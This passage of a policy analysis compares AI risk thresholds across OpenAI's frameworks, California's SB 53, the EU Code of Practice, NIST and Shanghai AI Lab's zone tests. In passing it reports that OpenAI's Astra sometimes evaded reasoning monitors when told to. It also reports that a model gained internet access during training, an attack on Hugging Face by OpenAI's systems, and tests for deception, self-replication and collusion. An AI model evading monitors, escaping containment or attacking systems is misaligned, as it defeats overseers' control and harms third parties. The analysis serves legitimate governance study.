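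OpenAI imposed restrictions based on the preliminary evidence it had on 7 August, though it could also have used the uncertainty as an excuse to wait for confirmation. By then the safeguards would have been ready, and its promise to halt would have had no effect. Its decision to act before confirming the result is the strongest evidence so far that a capability threshold can constrain a developer.

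The final judgement was also not entirely obvious. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has not set a number for "many". Its own experts gave Astra two well-protected targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and did not guide its research. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

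Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited those failures. The threshold's wording was vague enough to allow either decision, and OpenAI chose the more burdensome one by applying the label.

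The standard for release, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is also vague. In tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has other safeguards to catch some of what remains. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra had become harder to monitor. The monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules, so the overall risk may still have fallen. However, OpenAI has not committed to a level of monitorability below which it would delay a release.

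### Stopping when something goes wrong

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company wanted a broader approach that covered all of training. The framework had detected Astra's abilities, but it focused more on what a model can do than on whether the company could contain the model while training it.

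In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them had gained limited access to the internet. The cause was again an event and not a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and public release. Training now takes place without a live internet connection. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a research job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

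OpenAI had introduced a similar rule in August. It expects staff to pause the work if its monitors report that a model has probably breached a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

These rules do better on the first three tests than most capability thresholds. A connection to the internet either exists or does not, 30 minutes is a fixed limit, and the required action is to stop. Nobody has to interpret a vague term such as "many" systems. But such a rule takes effect only after a model has begun to do something it should not, and only if the monitors notice. OpenAI could not have used one in early August, before anything had gone wrong, to determine that Astra needed stronger protection.

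## Two laws compared: California's narrow definition and the EU's broad one

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the thresholds their own models reached in 2025 and 2026, and could rewrite them freely. Two laws now require the largest developers to have thresholds of some kind. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, covers sudden catastrophes. The European Union's AI Act also covers harm to public health, fundamental rights and society. Several companies must obey both laws, so their responses give some idea of what the broader definition adds.

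### What each law counts as a risk

SB 53 makes developers assess "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, gives the definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or losses of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

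- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition counts a cyberattack only if a model carries it out largely by itself. In the invented attack on a water utility, a criminal group supervised the model and used it as a tool, so the attack could fall outside the definition however many people died. OpenAI's thresholds also cover help to human attackers.

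The law is stricter about public information. A developer can disregard a danger if the model only repeats what anyone could find elsewhere, but not if the only other sources are other companies' foundation models. This prevents some of the risk creep that occurs when each company compares its model with those already on sale.

An earlier version of the bill set the severity floor at 100 people and required outside audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. The final law lowered the floor to 50 people but dropped the audits, so it covers smaller disasters with less outside checking.

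The AI Act has no such floor. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Harm that builds up over years can count, so the 1,000 scattered deaths a year from bad medical advice in the earlier example could qualify in Europe but not in California.

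The laws also differ in which models they cover. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much, and the European Commission can designate others. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. According to its developer, R1 used too little computation to qualify automatically, but the Commission could still designate it on other grounds, such as its number of users. California has no equivalent procedure, and its Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the definitions.

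### From six compulsory risks to four

The AI Act leaves open which systemic risks a developer has to assess, and the Code of Practice specifies them. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The list of risks changed with almost every draft:

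| | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; illegal discrimination | The same weapons; cyberattack; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; manipulation; illegal discrimination | The same weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; manipulation | Same four as the third draft |
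| Other risks | Developers may add them | Developers must consider them | Optional | Developers must consider them and decide which are systemic |
| Thresholds | Severity tiers for the dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk that developers identify | A tier of unacceptable risk for every systemic risk they identify | Compulsory only for the four | Compulsory for the four; other criteria possible for the rest |

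The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was the most demanding version on thresholds. It proposed a performance indicator for the share of identified risks that had a tier of unacceptable risk, with a target of 100%. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) removed all such indicators. It also removed discrimination from the compulsory risks and made two risks that developers previously had to consider optional: privacy, and sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults.

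The drafters justified this by saying that the optional risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by CDT, a digital rights organisation. CDT also infers that the drafters read the AI Act's definition narrowly, so that a risk is systemic only if it results from the capabilities that distinguish the most advanced models.

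The definition gives that reading some support. Older and smaller models discriminate too, so it is hard to call discrimination "specific" to the most advanced ones. CDT answers with research on African American English that found larger models processed the dialect better but produced more prejudiced output about it. CDT also argues that a risk's reach matters as much as its novelty, because many companies build on the same few models and a bias in one can spread to all their products.

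The claim that other laws already deal with these risks is weaker. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's biased model. The AI Act makes the company manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own tool or by giving users technical information. The company may be unable to correct a bias inside the model, and nobody else could end up responsible for it either. CDT finds similar gaps in EU privacy law, which regulators apply to AI models case by case, and in the EU's platform law, which requires only very large services to assess such risks.

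Neither of the drafters' reasons concerned measurement. When they put discrimination on the compulsory list in the second draft, they considered, among other things, whether developers could meaningfully assess a risk. Testers can measure discrimination by giving a model the same job application under different names and comparing the scores. Manipulation stayed on the list, although OpenAI still has no tiers for it. The compulsory risks are therefore not simply the ones that developers can measure best.

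### Who pressed for the changes?

Industry pressed for a lighter Code throughout. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) reports that companies, especially foreign ones, opposed strict measures on risk and copyright and repeatedly said they might not sign. American officials also tried to influence the text. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, companies had privileged access to Commission meetings and their own workshops. Experts in the working groups said the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft.

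Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues recount that, at a workshop for civil society that March, a participant argued Europe had to ask less of AI companies or miss out on their innovations. They regard the third draft as a sign of corporate pressure. A joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), asked Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen not to leave fundamental rights and the protection of children to voluntary measures.

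The timing fits their suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a company asked for discrimination to be removed from the list. The drafters' reading of the law could also explain the removal. Some companies also disliked what remained on the list. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face objected that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk", and worried about the effect on smaller organisations.

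The final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, partly restores a broad scope. Developers must again consider risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include mental health, discrimination, privacy, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. But the text still names four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, and only those four need tiers in every case. Torchio and Goodger are therefore too generous when they welcome the change as the end of the hierarchy between risks.

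### From risk scenario to acceptance decision

For each model, a signatory works through the following steps before release:

1. *Identify the risks.* The four compulsory risks are automatically included. For the wider set, the developer makes a list of what could be systemic and keeps each risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale.
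2. *Write scenarios.* The developer describes how each risk could lead to harm.
3. *Analyse.* It tests the model, gathers outside evidence such as incident records and expert interviews, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
4. *Compare with the tiers.* A tier is a level of risk that the developer defines mainly by what a model can do. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer adds a safety margin for errors, such as tests that understate the model's ability.
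5. *Decide.* The developer may proceed only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting, delaying or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment.

Companies' own thresholds stop being useful once a model has crossed the last one. The Code addresses this by requiring a developer to always have a higher tier to watch for. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

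A developer has more discretion over risks in the wider set. Suppose tests show that a new model gives lower scores to job applicants with foreign names. The developer has to consider discrimination, but if its older models do the same, it can conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It then explains its reasoning in a confidential report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and the process ends. If the bias grows with capability, the developer may have to treat it as systemic, but it can still decide that tiers are unsuitable and choose another criterion. By contrast, it must always treat cyberattacks as a systemic risk and use tiers for them.

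Of the four tests of an actionable threshold, the Code best meets the one on required response, because a developer may not proceed if a risk is unacceptable. It is weaker on fixing the level in advance, because a developer need not finalise its first framework until two weeks before it puts the model on the market, when it will probably already have many of the test results.

### Who sets the levels?

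Under both laws, developers set their own capability thresholds. Neither law contains one like the 30-point uplift in the water utility example. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use. A developer could set a threshold very high and still meet this requirement.

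Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so breaking a promise in it can break the law. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These requirements help show whether a company did what it said it would, but they don't affect how precise its promises are.

EU signatories must also justify their tiers, and the AI Office receives the full, unredacted framework. The second draft also included a request for tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible, and in line with any guidance from the AI Office. The final provisions on tiers don't include this request. Both laws leave the first decision to companies, although Koessler and colleagues would prefer to leave it to regulators.

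### One death or fifty

The EU's broader definition has clearer consequences after something goes wrong. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, in a serious incident:

- *Two days* for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- *Five days* for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- *Ten days* for a death.
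- *Fifteen days* for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident qualifies if it involves harm from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, or if unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control results in death or injury. Most deaths would therefore not qualify on their own. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

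The attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face shows the difference. A serious breach of another company's network would fit the EU's five-day category. California's law would require a report of the same attack only if it had caused enormous damage or involved deceiving OpenAI's own monitors.

The EU's reporting duties are among the few broad triggers that meet the standard for an actionable threshold. For deaths, the quantity is the number of deaths, the level is one, and the action is a report within ten days. Such a low level is practical because a report takes little work. A rule that withdrew a model after every death would be much harder to defend. The weak point is causation. A developer has to know or reasonably suspect that its model contributed to the death, and a chatbot's role in a death from untreated illness may go unnoticed.

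### One framework for both laws

OpenAI handles the two definitions together in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. The document is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's, but its definition is close to California's. It defines the term as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as examples. The definition doesn't mention public health or fundamental rights. OpenAI counts only deaths toward the 50, while California also counts serious injuries, so an attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 200 would meet California's casualty threshold but fall short of OpenAI's example.

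OpenAI assesses the Code's four compulsory risks and names no others from the wider set. SB 53 already covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control in some form. The main category that European law added to OpenAI's public framework is therefore manipulation, for which OpenAI has set no tiers or threshold.

For cyberattacks and weapons, OpenAI has three tiers:

| Tier | Cyberattack | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
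|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model helps no more than public resources do, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack. | The model offers little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts. |
| 2 | It gives small organisations substantial help, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. | It gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat. |
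| 3 | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. |

OpenAI describes the cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the table has no numbers, so two assessors could disagree about whether a target is "reasonably" hardened or help is "meaningful". The lowest cyber tier is also wide, since it includes both a model that repeats public information and one that gives real technical help to an attack in progress.

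OpenAI's upper weapons tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. The Code's compulsory weapons risk, one of the most established categories, also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI repeats its argument that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A third table covers loss of control, based on how well a model works alone and evades monitoring, but OpenAI calls most of it exploratory.

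The highest tiers for cyberattacks and biological threats closely match the Critical thresholds in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. For these risks, the laws gave OpenAI a reason to publish another document but did not lead it to set new levels.

OpenAI's older framework is stricter about how the company must respond to risk, since it includes a promise to halt development at the Critical tier. In the newer document, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with unacceptable risk unless further measures reduce the risk enough, but it doesn't match particular safeguards to particular tiers. California's duty to comply applies to the framework that OpenAI designated for the purpose, so it probably doesn't cover the promise to halt. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could offer another way to challenge a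 broken promise.

The version OpenAI gives to the AI Office may be more detailed. The Code requires the full framework to describe the safeguards for each tier, and it requires each model report to explain how the developer considered the wider set of risks. The public therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI examined discrimination or mental health and found no systemic risk, or barely examined them.

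### Enforcement since August 2026

Most large Western developers supported the Code or said they would sign it. By September 2025, Meta was the only one of the largest that had refused. Torchio and Goodger report that the AI Office gave signatories a one-year grace period for models released after 2 August 2025 and promised to be more lenient with them in any later proceedings. The grace period ended in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power under the AI Act to fine providers of general-purpose models.

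OpenAI released Astra a month later, and it is unclear whether the company complies with the Code. OpenAI found that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which is worded essentially the same as Tier 3 in the May 2026 framework. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and the published table ends at Tier 3. OpenAI may have added a fourth tier since then, or included one in the version for the AI Office. If it did neither, it would have no higher tier at which to reconsider Astra's successors.

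Outsiders can check little using official information. Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may receive the full report on a model only when the model is released. Torchio and Goodger criticise this timing because regulators may discover a danger too late. They also consider the office understaffed and compare it with the UK's AI Security Institute, which has about 250 staff.

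Reports to the state under California's law are also private. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, but incident reports and companies' assessments of the risks from their internal use of models are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year from January 2027. Until then, most public evidence of compliance comes from the developers.

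### New York, Illinois and Congress

Newer American laws and bills mostly add checks on large developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Three proposals in Congress would go further by letting the federal government block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put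 government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards for developers. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

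## What other broad frameworks produced

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer may not release a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. Most other broad assessments have different purposes, such as advising companies or informing governments, and were not meant to stop releases. The four tests of an actionable threshold are still useful for identifying what a broad finding would need before it could lead to a decision.

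### Twelve risks in the NIST profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary general guidance on AI risk in January 2023 and a companion on generative AI, known as AI 600-1, in July 2024. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote the companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, for organisations in every sector.

Two of the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile overlap with the developers' short lists: information security, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* names the other ten: confident falsehoods ("confabulation"); dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or degrading content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias; information integrity, which includes disinformation; intellectual property; "human-AI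 configuration", which includes relying too heavily on a system; and components from other suppliers.

NIST suggests more than 200 actions in response, according to *NIST*, a short summary by an organisation that commented on the document. These include setting minimum performance thresholds before approving a system and planning how to halt one that poses an unacceptable risk. NIST does not itself set a threshold for any of the twelve risks.

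Suppose a hospital is choosing a chatbot for its pharmacists. It could decide in advance to reject any system that invents a drug dose in more than 2 of 1,000 answers. That rule would have a measured quantity, a fixed level and a named action. A second hospital could set the level at 20 in 1,000 and follow NIST's advice equally well. Some of this freedom is sensible, since an invented number does less harm in a video game than in a prescription. But organizations don't have to report which level they chose or whether they kept to it, so outsiders can't tell whether the advice has ever stopped a system from being used.

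A change of government can also alter a broad list. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general guidance. The same edit to the companion would affect at least three of its twelve risks. NIST had not published a new version of the general guidance by May 2026.

### Reports that inform governments

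Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the group of about 100 experts who summarise the scientific evidence in it. They make no policy recommendations, and the report was never meant to set thresholds.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, was very broad. Besides misuse and malfunctions, it covered systemic risks to jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment, the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, and the gap between countries that can develop AI and those that can't. The February 2026 edition covered only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept two systemic risks, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, and dropped the separate chapters on privacy,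 copyright and the environment.

OpenAI's criteria exclude most job loss because it happens slowly, but job loss stayed on the list under Bengio's narrower scope. Narrowing the scope made the report more focused but did not bring it closer to setting a threshold, since the group still does not recommend action at any level of harm. The report's influence is indirect. For example, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety frameworks, cites the 2026 edition when it argues that some AI harms would leave no chance to learn from accidents.

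The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from China, comes closer to specifying where thresholds belong. It groups the risks into five areas: crime and other misuse, the reliability of information, critical systems, slow effects on society, and catastrophes. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the report, and its contributors include Chinese AI companies and foreign researchers.

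Where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends that developers test models before deployment against capability thresholds set in advance. Where effects accumulate, as in employment and education, it recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment. This approach is close to the third position, in which assessors analyse a broad range of risks but let only a narrow set trigger action, although the report bases it on a survey of all the risks rather than a calculation. The summary of its recommendations does not give threshold levels.

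Their own figures suggest that the monitoring half of this plan is weak. They used public information up to August 2026 to examine how prepared 24 countries were, and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. So when a developer leaves slow harms to governments, those governments often don't yet collect the evidence.

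### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, tried to combine a broad list of risks with thresholds. Their July 2025 framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks.

For each risk, analysts describe the setting in which a model operates, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. From this they derive two lines. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to it. The lines divide models into three zones:

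- *Green*: routine deployment with continuous monitoring.
- *Yellow*: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- *Red*: no further development or deployment, or neither, until someone has reduced the risk.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these zones to 18 models from seven developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. No model reached a red zone.

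| Area | Examples of what models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Break into servers and find a hidden text; turn a software flaw into a working attack | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Find errors in laboratory procedures; answer questions about hazardous substances | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion | Change opinions in conversation | Most yellow |
| Deception | Stay honest under pressure; show their full ability in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
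| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursue the goal they were given, without secretly serving another | All green |
| Self-replication | Install a working copy of themselves on another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Work with other AI agents to defraud people | No zone |

In the row on AI research, Google DeepMind's thresholds concern how much a model speeds up that research, while the Shanghai test checked for hidden goals during development. The green result is therefore no evidence that the models were poor researchers.

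Collusion was the only systemic risk that the laboratory tested, and the only area without a zone. The researchers explain that they could not assess this risk solely from the relationship between a model's capability and the risk. They report that safety scores for collusion gradually fell in newer models, but they had no threshold at which the fall would matter, and no obvious developer to hold responsible if the agents in a fraud came from several companies. The laboratory did not test any risks in the accident category or slower systemic effects such as job loss.

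For the other six areas, the framework does well on the first and third tests, since it has measured results and a named action for every zone. The second test is harder to judge because the laboratory published the framework and the results in the same month, after testing had ended. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that it drew the lines between zones before it saw the scores.

The fourth test exposes the main weakness. The laboratory was testing other organisations' models, most of them already public, and could not impose the safeguards that a yellow zone requires. Anyone could download the weights of 13 of the 18 models. A developer can't put such a model under "controlled deployment" after people have copied it, so a yellow result could affect only the next release.

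### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU has more experience of compulsory broad assessment with online platforms than with AI models. Its Digital Services Act applies the strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess their systemic risks every year, and also before they introduce a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law names four groups of risk:

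- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, children, and physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

Each company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

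The companies published their first assessments in late 2024. They typically rated the probability and severity of each risk, first without safeguards and then with them. These ratings relied heavily on their own staff's judgement, and the supporting figures often described moderation work. A platform might report that it removed 40 million posts in a year, but readers can't tell from that figure whether anyone was safer without an estimate of how many harmful posts people saw before and after.

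The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign groups, made similar criticisms in March 2025. It found too little data to check whether the safeguards worked, and little sign that the companies had consulted the people at risk. It also objected that the companies had focused more on what users post than on the design of their own products, such as the systems that choose what each user sees.

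Auditors had a related problem because the law does not define how small a remaining risk must be. They often had to judge companies by definitions the companies had written. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties the Commission was already investigating.

Still, the law has changed at least one product. In France and Spain in April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos and liking posts, and let them exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened an investigation because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction among children, and threatened to suspend the rewards scheme. TikTok suspended it within days, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

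In that case the trigger was a missing assessment, so nobody had to show that a certain number of children had become addicted. Whether a company assessed a feature before launch is a yes-or-no question, which makes this rule almost as easy to check as OpenAI's rule on internet connections during training. The rule is vague about which features are likely to have a "critical" effect.

The Commission's case against the online shop Temu was about the quality of its risk assessment. In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu had relied on general industry information instead of data on its own marketplace. The Commission's test purchases indicated that shoppers were very likely to come across baby toys and small electronics that broke EU rules. The share of unsafe toys in a sample would make a good threshold measure because regulators can measure it themselves and repeat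 the measurement later, but the law sets no level for it.

Risks to public debate have proved harder to act on. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading users with its blue ticks and for transparency failures. The Commission did not have to show that X had damaged an election or public debate.

### Do companies with longer lists have weaker thresholds?

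If covering more risks weakens thresholds, the effect might be visible among AI developers, whose lists of risks differ. METR recorded which risks each of twelve developers covered in December 2025. SaferAI scored the same twelve on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Two of SaferAI's scores are relevant to the question. One measures how well a company covers the main risks in the research literature. The other, labeled the threshold score in the table, measures how clearly the company defines the danger levels that should trigger safeguards.

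| Developer | Risks listed by METR | Capability thresholds? | Coverage score | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, AI research, cyberattack | Yes | 50% | 33% |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyberattack, self-improvement | Yes | 75% | 33% |
| Meta | Biological and chemical, cyberattack | Yes | 25% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Yes | 75% | 24% |
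| G42 | Biological, cyberattack | Yes | 25% | 22% |
| Microsoft | Weapons, cyberattack, autonomy | Yes | 25% | 22% |
| Amazon | Weapons, cyberattack, AI research | Yes | 25% | 21% |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes | 50% | 21% |
| Magic | Biological, cyberattack, AI research, self-replication | Yes | 50% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, discrimination | No | 25% | 15% |
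| Naver | Loss of control, misuse | No | 25% | 15% |
| Cohere | Malicious use (such as malware), harmful outputs (such as discrimination) | No | 10% | 15% |

("Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Misalignment" means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.)

The two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With only twelve companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.84, so there may be no relationship. But there is no sign that wider coverage goes with weaker thresholds.

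However, the coverage score measures only one kind of breadth. SaferAI looks for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control, and NVIDIA gets no comparable credit for including discrimination. If breadth means covering everyday harms to people's rights, NVIDIA and Cohere are the broadest of the twelve, and they share the lowest threshold score with Naver. Two companies picked at random would have a 1 in 22 chance of both being in the bottom three. This is weak evidence of a link, because NVIDIA and Cohere attracted attention partly for having no thresholds. Both also differ from the leading developers in other ways. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Cohere may see little need for a bioweapons threshold if it doesn't expect its models to be the first to reach one.

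### What NVIDIA and Cohere have instead

NVIDIA comes close to a threshold. It gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64, using this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Hazards that are harder to detect or predict score higher. In NVIDIA's example, disinformation scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after the company blocks harmful prompts. The block's only stated effect is to make the hazard less likely, so under the formula it must cut the hazard's frequency by about 90%. SaferAI objects that NVIDIA doesn't explain how it arrived at these numbers or why 5 is acceptable. NVIDIA also promises to pause development "when necessary" without naming a score that would trigger a pause. A sentence such as "we will not release a model that scores above 10 on any hazard" would specify both the threshold and the action, though the estimates behind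 the score would still need evidence.

NVIDIA names public tests for biased language and false statements, so it did not omit the level for lack of tests. It admits that few public tests directly target the more extreme risks. Its formula also favours fast harms by giving a lower score to hazards that develop gradually, other things being equal, so a broad list can still rank slow effects near the bottom.

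Cohere deliberately focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It argues that research on extreme risks is immature and that studies of biological weapons have not properly compared language models with ordinary internet search. It received the highest mark of the twelve, 75%, for prioritizing the most probable and severe harms. Cohere rates harms for a particular use, such as writing code for a company that handles private data, and notes that the same model would have a different risk profile as a consumer chatbot.

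Cohere also has a rule that it will only release a new model if evaluations show "no significant regressions" from the last one it launched. This rule includes a measurement, a level and a decision, so it meets more of the four tests than the company's scores suggest. But the level can drift. If Cohere treated a drop of less than 2 points as insignificant, five releases in a row could lose almost 10 points without breaking the rule. The rule would also allow a dangerous model if the previous one was equally dangerous.

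### Narrow lists, vague thresholds

A short list doesn't guarantee precise thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were mostly qualitative. xAI set numerical ones, and would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. The Institute points out that xAI did not connect these numbers to specific threat scenarios or safeguards.

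The numbers are also lenient. If a model answered 1 restricted question in 20 and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. According to SaferAI, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack.

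All these scores have limits besides the small number of companies. SaferAI's staff read only the published frameworks, so the scores don't reflect private procedures or whether a company keeps its promises. They checked whether a commitment was present, which doesn't show whether a threshold is too high to be useful. They took their criteria from a framework that SaferAI had helped write, and SaferAI had also advised G42 on its document. The scores predate Anthropic's new policy of February 2026 and Google DeepMind's revision of April 2026.

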